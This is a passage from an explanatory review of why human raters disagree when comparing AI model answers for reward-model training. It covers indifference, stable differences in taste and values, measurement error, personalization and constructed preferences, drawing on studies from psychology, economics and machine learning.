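Even when the assumptions hold, τ doesn't show why people differ. Saravanan and colleagues note that it may reflect lasting values or a lasting misreading of the instructions. The model also has no separate term for constructed judgments. If Omar forms his opinion from the heading and the list, and would do so every time he saw them, the model treats it as a stable lean. If he forms it from whatever catches his eye that day, the model treats it as a slip. A cue that sways everyone the same way shifts μ. High repeat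 agreement is therefore evidence against indifference, but it doesn't show that Omar had a settled standard before he was asked.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated raters. One simulation had 360 pairs, divided equally among cases where the right response was to average out noise, to personalize, or to ask for more information. Each pair received 512 forced votes and up to 64 repeats and 64 judgments with a tie option. With forced votes alone, a developer could do no better than chance at telling the three cases apart. Repeats let the developer identify the cases that called for personalizing, and the tie option did the same for those that called for more information. Only the combination reliably identified all three. The simulation confirms the algebra, but its raters had no memory and flipped fair coins because the researchers programmed them that way.

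Diagnosing individual pairs would also require many repeats. According to the formula, guaranteeing a correct diagnosis of all 360 of these pairs with 95 percent probability takes about 20,000 repeats per pair. That is a worst-case figure, and far fewer were enough in the simulation, but even 64 repeats is far more than developers collect. Estimating the average τ of a whole dataset is much more practical.

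### Items, raters and occasions

Psychologists and survey researchers have long divided measurement error by its source, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to machine-learning labels. It splits the error in a label into three parts: one from the item, which may be ambiguous to everybody; one from the rater, who may be habitually strict or poorly informed; and one from the occasion, such as a noisy room or the end of a long shift. For subjective tasks, it adds a term for the rater's own reading of the particular item, so two people can give different labels and each be right on their own reading.

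In this scheme, pairs that divide everyone correspond to item effects, and the two camps correspond to lasting differences between raters. As in Saravanan and colleagues' model, a rater must judge the same item more than once before we can separate the rater's own reading of it from a passing mood. If Omar judges the leap-year pair only once, his pick could reflect either one.

Chew and colleagues tried the method on 500 items from a language task in which people decide whether one statement follows from another. Four raters labeled every item and explained their labels. Two months later, the same four reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them.

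The main source of variation in errors depended on what counted as an error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, items accounted for most of the variance that the model assigned to a source (0.55, against 0.09 for raters and 0.05 for occasions). Raters accounted for nearly all of it (1.41, against almost nothing for items) when an error meant a label that the rater herself later rejected. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a departure from the consensus, but raters mostly stood by their labels on these items and had lower odds of rejecting them than on other items.

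Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in this task comes largely from stable differences between people, but the evidence is suggestive at best. With only four raters, one person who rejected many of her own labels could produce most of the variance between raters. A rejected label is also hard to interpret, because the rater may have made a mistake the first time or changed her mind since. The task has logical constraints that a choice between two chatbot answers lacks, so the proportions may not apply to preference data. Chew and colleagues warn that the sources of disagreement are hard to separate when there are few raters or few repeats. They recommend having more people judge the same items and asking them again over time.

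## Indifference: close pairs and forced choices

If Ruth and Omar barely care which answer to the leap-year question wins, that is enough to explain why they picked different ones. Psychologists long ago derived a formula for how often people with such weak preferences should disagree, and developers still build most reward models on a version of it.

### A value for each answer, plus noise

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option has a typical value to us, but seems somewhat better or worse than that each time we judge it. We choose whichever option seems better at the moment, so our choice between two options will often change if their values are nearly equal and almost never if they are far apart. Economists call this a random-utility model.

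Thurstone assumed that impressions vary along a bell curve. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs* (1952), used a formula that gives very similar predictions and is easier to calculate with. If *d* is the value of answer A minus the value of answer B, then

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, show how this follows from random utility if the noise on each answer has a Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided. They also point out that choices reveal the gap only relative to the noise, so if both double, every probability stays the same. A pair can therefore look close because the answers are nearly equal or because the raters were distracted.

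Several later models allow ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper in which a judge calls a tie whenever the two options seem closer than some threshold. The table uses a threshold of 0.5, chosen for illustration.

| Gap (*d*) | Chance of choosing A | Expected agreement, forced choice | Ties, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 24% |
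| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 23% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 20% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 11% |

Agreement rises slowly at first as the gap between two answers grows. Even when 73 percent of picks favor the same answer, two raters agree only 61 percent of the time. The usual agreement range of 60 to 75 percent is what we would see if every pair had a gap of about 1 to 1.8.

If indifference explains most disagreement, raters should agree more when the gap between two responses is larger, and they should call ties mainly on close pairs and hesitate most over them. The noise must also come from each rater's choices varying from moment to moment, since firm tastes that differ between raters could fit the same formula.

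The first prediction holds up well in OpenAI's summarization data, where the researchers' agreement was 65 percent on the hardest comparisons and 80 percent on the easiest, corresponding to gaps of about 1.2 and 2.1. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe two pairs of summaries from the same data that each received 22 votes. In the first pair, both summaries of a post about a road trip ask whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones, and the votes split 11 to 11. In the second pair, one summary explains that a woman's married boyfriend is separated but still lives with his wife, while the other leaves out the separation and garbles what her friends think. The summary that mentions the separation received all 22 votes.

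Anthropic's data probably contains many pairs like the road-trip one, since models of the same family wrote both answers. Shen and colleagues tested several datasets for noise by reversing a growing share of the labels and retraining reward models on them. Models trained on Anthropic's data moved toward 50–50 predictions after fewer reversals than models trained on UltraFeedback, which suggests that Anthropic's labels were noisier to begin with.

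### When raters call a tie

Ties are common when raters can record them. They make up 26 percent of the judgments in the version of MultiPref used in *ResponseRank* (2025) and 20 percent of the judgments by Dsouza and Kovatchev's students. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote on the replies, 30 to 40 percent of votes are ties. But raters' habits or instructions may affect the rate as much as the answers do. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Hindi raters recorded a tie on overall quality for 2 percent of pairs and Urdu raters for 33.5 percent.

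Some pairs looked close to both students. Both called a tie on 9 pairs in 100, compared with the 4 expected if each had assigned ties at random to 20 percent of pairs. Still, when one student called a tie, the other had a preference more than half the time.

Two studies of Chatbot Arena differ on whether ties indicate evenly matched models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties were hardly more common between models with similar ratings than between models with different ones. Ties were 37 percent more likely on the easiest questions than on others, and 35 percent more likely on the most objective ones. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties were more common between evenly matched models, with a median of 21 percent of votes compared with 11 percent for other pairs.

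Neither study measures the gap that matters here, which is between two answers rather than two models. A weak model and a strong one can both name the capital of France, and two equally strong models can write very different poems. Tang and colleagues found extra ties on easy, objective questions, where two answers are most likely to match. Their result counts against treating a tie as proof that two models are equally good, but we'd expect it if people call ties when two answers are equally good.

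### Slight preferences when ties are barred

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected direct comparisons of the HelpSteer2 answers without a tie option, to prevent noncommittal ratings and make raters look for small differences. Raters could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid. The researchers then averaged the three most similar judgments on each pair. A third of the pairs came out as "slightly better" and another 22 percent averaged to zero, so more than half were close or contested.

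The same raters had also scored each answer separately. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5 percent showed a preference in the averaged comparisons, and the researchers take this as a sign that comparing answers picks up differences that scoring misses. Random choices by indifferent raters could produce the same result. If each rater picks at random between the two "slightly better" options, three raters will all choose the same answer 25 percent of the time. With four raters, keeping the three most similar judgments gives three that agree 62.5 percent of the time, and with five raters it always does.

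It is also unclear whether raters mean the same thing by "slightly" from one project to the next. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, found that judgments on general, science and coding prompts peaked at a plain "better", while those on multilingual prompts clustered around the middle of the scale, as judgments had in HelpSteer2. They suggest that the vendor Scale AI may train its raters to give firmer judgments than the vendor that handled the multilingual prompts, or that the multilingual prompts, taken from an older collection, were easier. Neither explanation covers every case, because Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2, and the coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones.

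If raters use stated strength to report how large a gap they see between two answers, it should still predict agreement. Khorasani and colleagues checked this in HelpSteer3. They held out one rater's judgment and, where the other raters favored the same answer, compared it with theirs. The held-out rater agreed 96 percent of the time when the others' preferences were slight and 100 percent when they were stronger.

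We can learn very little from those perfect scores, because HelpSteer3 filtered its data before release. It kept the three most similar judgments on each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. On its scale, "better" counts as 2 and a slight preference for the other answer as −1, a difference of 3. So if two of the three raters said "better" and the third preferred the other answer, the pair was dropped. A pair with a dissenter could be kept only if the other two raters had slight preferences.

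Unfiltered judgments would be better evidence. In a repeat study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people stuck with 74 percent of their "much better" choices and 59 percent of their "slightly better" ones, but with only 75 comparisons, the difference could be due to chance.

### Going back and forth

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, looked for hesitation directly. They had 300 people on Prolific compare 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, with three people judging each pair. The screen blurred all the text except the part under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could follow the order in which each rater read the prompt and the two answers. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, or roughly 62 percent raw agreement between two balanced options.

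Raters who went back and forth between the two answers were more likely to disagree with others, while those who simply re-read something were more likely to agree. Both results make sense if most re-reading is a final check. Raters went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38 percent of cases and to the one they rejected in 25 percent, and three quarters of those who re-read anything finished on their chosen answer. Going back and forth, which happened in about 18 percent of cases, looks more like indecision.

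Raters who disagreed also read about 7 percent more slowly and moved between sections slightly more often. These differences are small, and the blurred screen made reading less natural. The study doesn't show that close answers caused the hesitation. The researchers thought very similar answers might prompt more re-reading, but they found no correlation between similarity and re-reading. Omar might also go back and forth between two very different answers because he can't decide whether accuracy or detail matters more.

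### Wavering over simple bets

People waver even over choices that they understand completely, so the long texts and vague instructions in preference comparisons may not explain all the wavering there. In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered students and National Guardsmen small bets for real money, with known odds. As the prize rose, people took a bet more and more often, rather than switching at some point from always refusing it to always taking it. The increase followed the kind of smooth curve that a random-utility model predicts.

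In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (1994), John Hey and Chris Orme had 80 people choose between 100 pairs of lotteries and then make the same choices again some days later. About a quarter of the choices changed, even though people could say they were indifferent. If raters of model answers are no steadier than that, momentary noise could account for most of the disagreement between them. The comparison is doubtful, though, because a lottery, unlike a model answer, has only a few prizes and probabilities to weigh.

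In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people to make some choices between two lotteries three times in a row, and told them in advance about the repetition, so forgetting could not explain a change of answer. Most people still changed their answers, mainly when neither lottery was clearly better. Some paid a small fee to have a coin flip decide. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay for a coin flip, because she can pick either option for free. People who pay seem to care about the choice but find it hard to make.

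### Equally good, or better in different ways

Philosophers call two options incomparable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. The leap-year answers could be incomparable for Omar. The short one is more accurate, the long one is more informative, and he may have no way to weigh one quality against the other. On a form with a single tie button, his response would be the same as that of someone who finds the answers equally good.

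A small improvement can separate the two cases. Suppose Omar can't choose between the short and long answers, and an editor then fixes an awkward phrase in the short one. Omar clearly prefers the edited version to the original. If he had been indifferent before, he should now prefer the edited short answer to the long one. If he still can't choose, he wasn't indifferent. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called this pattern the mark of incommensurability.

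The Bradley-Terry formula rules out the pattern because it makes win rates depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. If the original short answer ties with the long one, their scores are equal, so an edited version that beats the original 90 percent of the time must also beat the long one 90 percent of the time.

The test needs repeated judgments or a tie option for each rater. Group votes alone could mislead, since half the raters might firmly prefer short answers and half long ones. They would all like the edit to the short answer, but the vote between it and the long answer would stay at 50–50, even though no rater found the two incomparable. The edit also has to be noticeable. By Lee's rule of thumb, detecting a shift from 50 to 55 percent takes about 1,050 votes.

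A rater may have been torn if one answer seemed better in some ways and the other better in others. MultiPref would be a good place to look for such pairs, because its raters also said which answer was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless. How often these judgments conflict probably depends on the material. In *PRIMEAPE*, English raters found the two answers equally truthful in 86 percent of pairs, so accuracy could conflict with something else in at most 14 percent. Yoruba raters found them equally truthful in only 28 percent.

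### Disagreement on pairs that aren't close

Indifference accounts for a substantial minority of the disagreement among Dsouza and Kovatchev's students. If each tie had been replaced with a coin flip, two students would have disagreed on an average of 34.5 of every 100 pairs, including 15.5 that at least one of them had called a tie. When both students had a preference, they still disagreed 28 percent of the time.

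That remaining disagreement doesn't refute the random-utility account. A rater who calls a tie finds the two answers close at that moment, but might see a difference the next day. If every pair has a gap of 1 and the raters share the same values, throwing out all ties at the table's threshold raises agreement only from 61 to 65 percent. A gap of about 1.3 on every pair, with a slightly higher threshold, would reproduce both the students' tie rate and their 72 percent agreement on the rest. But one pick in six would then go to the answer that the rater usually finds worse. That's a lot of slips, and calling such raters indifferent would be misleading.

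Other data also point to disagreement beyond close pairs. In HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 when the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments on each pair and dropped the 10 percent of pairs on which even those were far apart. Removing the pairs whose average rating was zero then raised it only to 0.878. Some of the outlying judgments discarded in the first step may have been noise on close pairs, so this comparison probably understates the role of indifference. Two pools of raters compared in *Whose Gold?* (2026) named opposite winners on 29.8 percent of items, not counting ties. Zhang and colleagues report that on 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better, which is hard to explain by indifference.

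## Stable differences in taste and values between raters

Raters who strongly prefer opposite answers may consistently want different things from an answer. Researchers have good evidence that raters disagree over matters of taste, but much less evidence that a rater's taste carries over from one pair of answers to the next.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They focused on diverging pairs, where raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. These pairs make up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2.

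The researchers examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list the same way. Many pairs had more than one cause, so each column below adds up to about 160 percent.

| Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which of two readings of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
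| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request is safe to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Helping or declining | 5% | 4% |
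| Refuse or refuse | Two ways of declining | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken text | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences, not errors. They write that more than 75 percent involve factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. The mix of causes depends on the prompts. Safety and competing refusals are common causes in MultiPref but absent from HelpSteer2, probably because MultiPref includes prompts that Anthropic's raters wrote to provoke bad behavior.

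### From a difference in style to a lasting taste

The evidence that errors cause only a minority of disagreements is stronger than the evidence for individual tastes. The researchers assigned the causes themselves, after the fact, and agreed only moderately on which causes applied to a pair (kappa was about 0.59). They also coded only pairs that raters disagreed on. Two answers to the same prompt often differ in length even when every rater picks the same one. To show that length causes disagreement, the researchers would need to find that lengths differ more in the pairs raters disagreed on than in the others.

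A rate of 39 percent also does not require raters to differ in taste. In the earlier example of four people who each pick the more popular answer 90 percent of the time, slips alone would produce at least one dissenter on 34 percent of pairs. Most of these pairs would meet the definition as long as at least one person had a strong preference. Strong preferences on both sides are harder to explain as slips, but they show only how raters felt at the time.

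Raters can also disagree because they interpret a prompt differently, rather than because their tastes differ. One HelpSteer2 prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one answer the model described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed the line where a user would type a command. A rater who prefers the second may have understood the request differently, and we can infer little from that about what she will choose on unrelated prompts.

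Raters' own explanations are better evidence of why they disagree than a researcher's guess. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, had three people judge 160 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data and explain every judgment. The raters could also call both answers good or both bad. The researchers examined cases without consensus and attributed 29 percent of the disagreement to different criteria, such as preferring a direct answer to a follow-up question, and 28 percent to questions with no right answer, such as where to travel. They attributed only 2 percent to mislabeling.

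The largest share, 37 percent, came from raters applying different thresholds. When two answers both fail to give useful tips for keeping cool, for example, one rater might call both bad while another likes the wording of one. The stricter rater may always be strict, or she may have been in a bad mood, and we can't tell which from her note on that one pair. Yeh and colleagues also found many more errors elsewhere in the data. Among cases where the original label contradicted all eight reward models they consulted and most of their own raters, they attributed 64 percent to mislabeling.

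Evidence that a rater has a lasting taste has to come from that rater's choices on many pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not analyze the labels by rater, but the average MultiPref rater judged about 225 pairs, which would be enough to look for a lasting preference for longer or shorter responses.

### Predicting a rater's next choice

If a rater's tastes are stable, her choices on old pairs should help predict her choices on new ones. A developer can test this by fitting one reward model to everybody's choices and another that also uses the rater's identity. If the second predicts held-out choices better, raters differ in some way that persists across pairs.

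In the earlier populations where two raters agree 73 percent of the time, knowing who the rater is improves predictions only if raters differ in taste. When careless raters share the same standards, a pooled model that predicts the more popular answer is right 84 percent of the time, and adding the rater's identity doesn't help. When raters split into camps of 84 and 16 percent and always follow their camp's taste, the pooled model is also right 84 percent of the time, but a model given each rater's camp is always right. When the camps are 91 and 9 percent and raters follow their own taste on 92 percent of pairs, adding the camp raises accuracy from 84 to 92 percent.

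In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) also describe the room for personalization as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and raters' consistency with themselves. They doubt that this consistency exceeds 0.9. They tested eight personalization methods on three datasets. Only one dataset contained real raters, the five most active in OpenAI's summarization data. At least one of the five disagreed with the majority on 49 percent of pairs, but each agreed with the majority 81 to 87 percent of the time.

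The best personalized method came out ahead on all three datasets, but with the real raters it had little room to improve on a model that predicted the majority's choice. Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgments, so they couldn't tell whether the 13 to 19 percent of choices that went against the majority reflected minority tastes or mistakes. The high agreement with the majority is also partly automatic because each rater's own vote counts toward it, and five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69 percent of the time.

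In the other two datasets, AI models acted as the raters and were designed to be perfectly consistent. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) started with real people's choices but added simulated ones until there were 50 per prompt. Simulations like these show that a method can find stable tastes where they exist, but not how much of real raters' disagreement such tastes explain.

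Pooled models do badly at predicting what suits a particular person. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores for personalized answers correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.3. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that general reward models fall far short of near-perfect accuracy when the right choice depends on a user's own criteria. But these results don't show that a rater's past choices would predict their preferences any better. In the first study, even trained raters agreed only moderately.

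The test also needs many choices per rater. Suppose a rater doesn't care about length and picks the longer answer half the time on average. Over 19 comparisons, her share of longer answers could easily fall between 27 and 73 percent. The range narrows to 38 to 62 percent over 67 comparisons, and to 43 to 57 percent over 225. In PRISM, a public dataset of about 1,500 people's judgments of AI conversations, the median rater made 19 comparisons, so a rater who seems to prefer long answers may have picked them by chance.

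### Lasting habits that leave choices unchanged

PRISM participants also scored answers from 0 to 100, and *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used these scores to look for individual rating habits. It took a reward model trained on everyone's preferences and adjusted the model's scores for each of 1,394 people using two numbers. One accounts for a person's baseline, since some people give high marks to everything, and the other for how widely their marks vary. To avoid reading too much into a few ratings, *PEBS* moved each person's numbers toward the average, moving them further when the estimates were less certain.

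Adjusting for each person's baseline and spread cut the typical error on held-out scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points, an 8.6 percent reduction. People therefore use the scale in lasting, individual ways. But the adjustment did not improve predictions of which of two answers a person preferred, and accuracy stayed at 68.3 percent. Raj proves that a personal baseline and a positive personal spread can never change which answer scores higher. For example, if Ruth gives two answers 40 and 55 while Omar gives them 75 and 90, they both prefer the second. Most of the improvement came from the baseline, and that part appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they no longer contained any information about the answers.

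In another task, individual habits became clear only over many judgments. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four people who decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained each decision. Given one decision and its explanation, a program could identify the person 57 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. With averages over 50 decisions, it was right 96 percent of the time. The people differed in how often they used each label, but the program also read their explanations and could have recognized their writing style, which can stay steady even when a person's opinions don't.

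### Values, and answers that don't bring them out

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers each. Two answers expressed opposing values, such as secular and traditional ones, the third struck a balance, and the fourth was a model's default answer. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. In every country, most people averaged near the middle, but many had clear leanings.

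Averaging each person's choices over many prompts is a step toward measuring a lasting trait, but these averages also differ by chance. If the prompts were divided about evenly between the study's two main dimensions of values, each person's score on a dimension is based on roughly seven choices. About a quarter of people who chose at random would then score below 0.35 or above 0.65. Correlating people's scores on half the prompts with their scores on the other half would show how much of the variation reflects consistent differences between people.

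Ordinary preference data may hide real differences in values. On average across 21 models, four answers sampled from the same model included at least one with traditional values only 15 percent of the time. If both answers to a question about grief offer secular comfort, a religious rater can't show that she would prefer an appeal to faith. People with opposed values may then agree, or disagree over something else, such as length. Differences in values therefore probably explain less of the disagreement in standard datasets than they would if the answers were more varied.

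The same team released a dataset called Community Alignment to address this. They told a model to write answers that expressed diverse values, then collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters, with a median of 67 per rater. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. This makes the dataset much better than PRISM for testing whether a rater's choices on some prompts predict her choices on others.

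### How much a rater's background explains

Raters' judgments differ on average between demographic groups. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) reports that age, politics and education affected raters' judgments of fairness. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 262 people rated how offensive comments were, and the ratings varied with race and age but hardly differed between men and women.

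These differences explain little about individuals, however. Raj tested whether six characteristics, including age, region, education and politics, predicted how people used the PRISM scale. After correcting for the number of tests, Raj found only one relationship, between gender and the baseline, which accounted for 1.8 percent of the variance. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) similarly reports that demographics explained very little of how far people's labels differed from an AI model's, and that the particular rater and item explained much more.

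Even a clear difference between groups can have almost no effect on agreement. If 55 percent of younger raters and 45 percent of older ones pick the long leap-year answer, a large enough study will detect the gap. But two raters from the same age group will disagree 49.5 percent of the time, and two from different groups 50.5 percent, so knowing that Ruth is older than Omar hardly helps explain why they chose differently. Their individual tastes could still explain a great deal, because people of the same age and politics may differ over how long an answer should be.

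### What a pooled model recovers from two groups

If raters do fall into two lasting groups, a reward model trained without data on group membership can learn a ranking that misrepresents both. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as a rater's group.

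Suppose there is a third leap-year answer, which explains the rule in a single sentence. Sixty percent of raters share Omar's taste for detail and rank the answers long, short, one-sentence. The other 40 percent share Ruth's dislike of errors and rank them short, one-sentence, long. All raters always choose according to their ranking. If they compare every pair equally often, the results are as follows.

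| Answer | Wins against long | Wins against short | Wins against one-sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| One-sentence | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so the answer with the most wins overall gets the highest score. Voting theorists call ranking by total wins the Borda count. Here the short answer scores highest, and the fitted model predicts it will beat the long one 58 percent of the time, although 60 percent of raters prefer the long one.

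The one-sentence answer causes the reversal even though no rater ranks it first. Every rater prefers the short answer to the one-sentence answer, but raters like Ruth also prefer the one-sentence answer to the long one. Without the one-sentence answer, the model would learn that the long answer wins 60 percent of the time, which is correct for the population but not for any single rater. The ranking therefore depends on which other answers happen to be in the data as well as on what people want.

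More data of the same kind won't fix this, but knowing who made each choice would, because a developer could then fit a separate model to each group. In a toy example with two raters, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovers each rater's preferences without any record of who chose what. This works because the researchers knew the right model of how the two raters chose. A developer with choices from thousands of strangers would have to guess that model.

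### Different values or different readings of "helpful"

A personalized model could also learn to predict Ruth's and Omar's choices if they differed only in how they read the question, such as if Ruth took "better" to mean more accurate and Omar took it to mean more informative. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect this problem.

They suggest borrowing a method from psychological testing called differential item functioning. Researchers match people who give similar answers overall, then look for questions that the matched people answer differently, which suggests that they understand those questions differently. For preference comparisons, a developer could also make the criterion more specific, for example by telling raters that the person asking is a student who will copy the dates into an essay. If Omar now chooses the short answer, he and Ruth had probably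 been imagining different readers. If he knows about the essay and agrees that the long answer is less accurate, but still prefers the long answer, he gives accuracy less weight than she does.

If raters disagree because they interpret "helpful" differently, they need clearer instructions, and personalizing the model instead would preserve the misunderstanding. If raters interpret the word the same way and still disagree, clearer instructions won't help. Someone then has to decide whose preference the model should follow, or whether to give different people different answers.

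### What would count against lasting differences

By the repeat identity, the most direct evidence against stable differences between raters would be raters who disagree with themselves as often as with each other. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a genuine preference should also stay the same under an equivalent wording, predict what the person does, and fit with their related attitudes. For example, a rater with a lasting taste for short answers should tend to ask chatbots to be brief.

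Data that developers already have could also count against stable differences. Suppose each rater's comparisons were split into odd- and even-numbered pairs. If how often raters chose the longer answer in one half were unrelated to how often they did so in the other, they would not differ in any general taste for length, even if length often seemed to divide them. The same test would work for headings or technical detail. Personalized models would also have to predict held-out choices no better than pooled models. That result would be weak evidence if each rater had made only 19 comparisons or if the answers all expressed the same values, but serious evidence if each rater had made hundreds of varied comparisons.

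Differences that pass these tests may still not reflect what raters value. Omar, for example, may always pick the answer with headings because it looks thorough, not because he wants the extra history. A developer would have to show him the same text without the headings to find out.

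## Judgments formed during the comparison: the theory and what it predicts

Someone with a settled preference should express the same preference however we ask, provided the questions mean the same thing. This requirement is called procedure invariance. Weighing meets it, since the heavier of two stones sinks on a pan balance and also gives the higher reading on a kitchen scale. The theory of constructed preference grew out of experiments in which people violated this requirement, ranking the same two options one way when they chose between them and the opposite way when they priced them.

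### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1;
- a long shot, with a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

On average the safe bet pays 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot pays 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students looked at six pairs of bets and chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. A student who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it than for the long shot.

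The students chose the safe bet 51 percent of the time but asked a higher price for it only 12 percent of the time. Nearly three quarters of them asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the prize and lowering it for the chance of losing, but not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds affect it more. On average, the students asked for $3.56 more than the long shots were worth.

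Carelessness can't explain these reversals, because it would produce about as many in one direction as in the other. Students chose the safe bet but asked a higher price for the long shot in 42.5 percent of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1 percent. The students weren't indifferent either. They rated the strength of each choice from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), averaging 2.94, and felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others.

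Reversals continued when 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel and made every decision three times. According to the transcript of one interview by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student had chosen the safer of two bets all three times, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. He ranked the bets consistently within each task, but the two tasks gave opposite rankings. An experimenter could have sold him the riskier bet for 550 points, swapped it for the safer one, bought that back for 400, and started again with a profit of 150. The researchers described a cycle like this to students who wouldn't revise their answers. Of the 11 students they interviewed, six changed something after a little persuasion and three after hearing about the cycle, but two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

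The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the work in 1979, hoping to discredit it. They listed 13 possible flaws and artifacts, then raised the incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted (Slovic, 1995, *The Construction of Preference*).

These experiments show that reversals can happen, but they provide little evidence about how common reversals are elsewhere. Lichtenstein and Slovic paired bets of nearly equal value that differed sharply in odds and prize. Nobody should expect people to reverse themselves when one bet is far better than the other.

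### Weights that change with the task

One early experiment suggests that people weigh different features of a bet when choosing than when pricing. Students judged 49 pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot. They chose the safe bet 73 percent of the time when the long shot carried the bigger possible loss, and 34 percent of the time otherwise. The size of the loss had no such effect on their prices. The size of the prize affected which bet they priced higher, but not which they chose.

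*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) turned this into a general theory, in which the weight a person gives to each quality depends on the task. People give more weight to the quality they consider most important when they choose between two options than when they adjust one option to match the other. Slovic describes a test with two road-safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Two thirds of people chose that program over the cheaper one. Others saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. The program that saved more lives actually cost $55 million, so anyone who filled in a lower cost for it should have chosen the cheaper program. Judged this way, only 4 percent favored the program that saved more lives.

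Slovic had found something similar with less emotional material. People adjusted pairs of options, such as two baseball players with different batting averages and home runs, until they judged the two equally good. When they had to choose between them in a later session, they tended to take the one that was better on the more important quality rather than dividing at random. People who would give the leap-year answers equal marks might therefore all pick the accurate one when forced to choose, because "it has no mistakes" is an easy reason to give.

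Slovic's other explanation is that people give more weight to information that comes in the same units as their answer. A prize in dollars is easier to translate into a price in dollars than a probability is. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent. They didn't disappear, so matching units can be only part of the cause.

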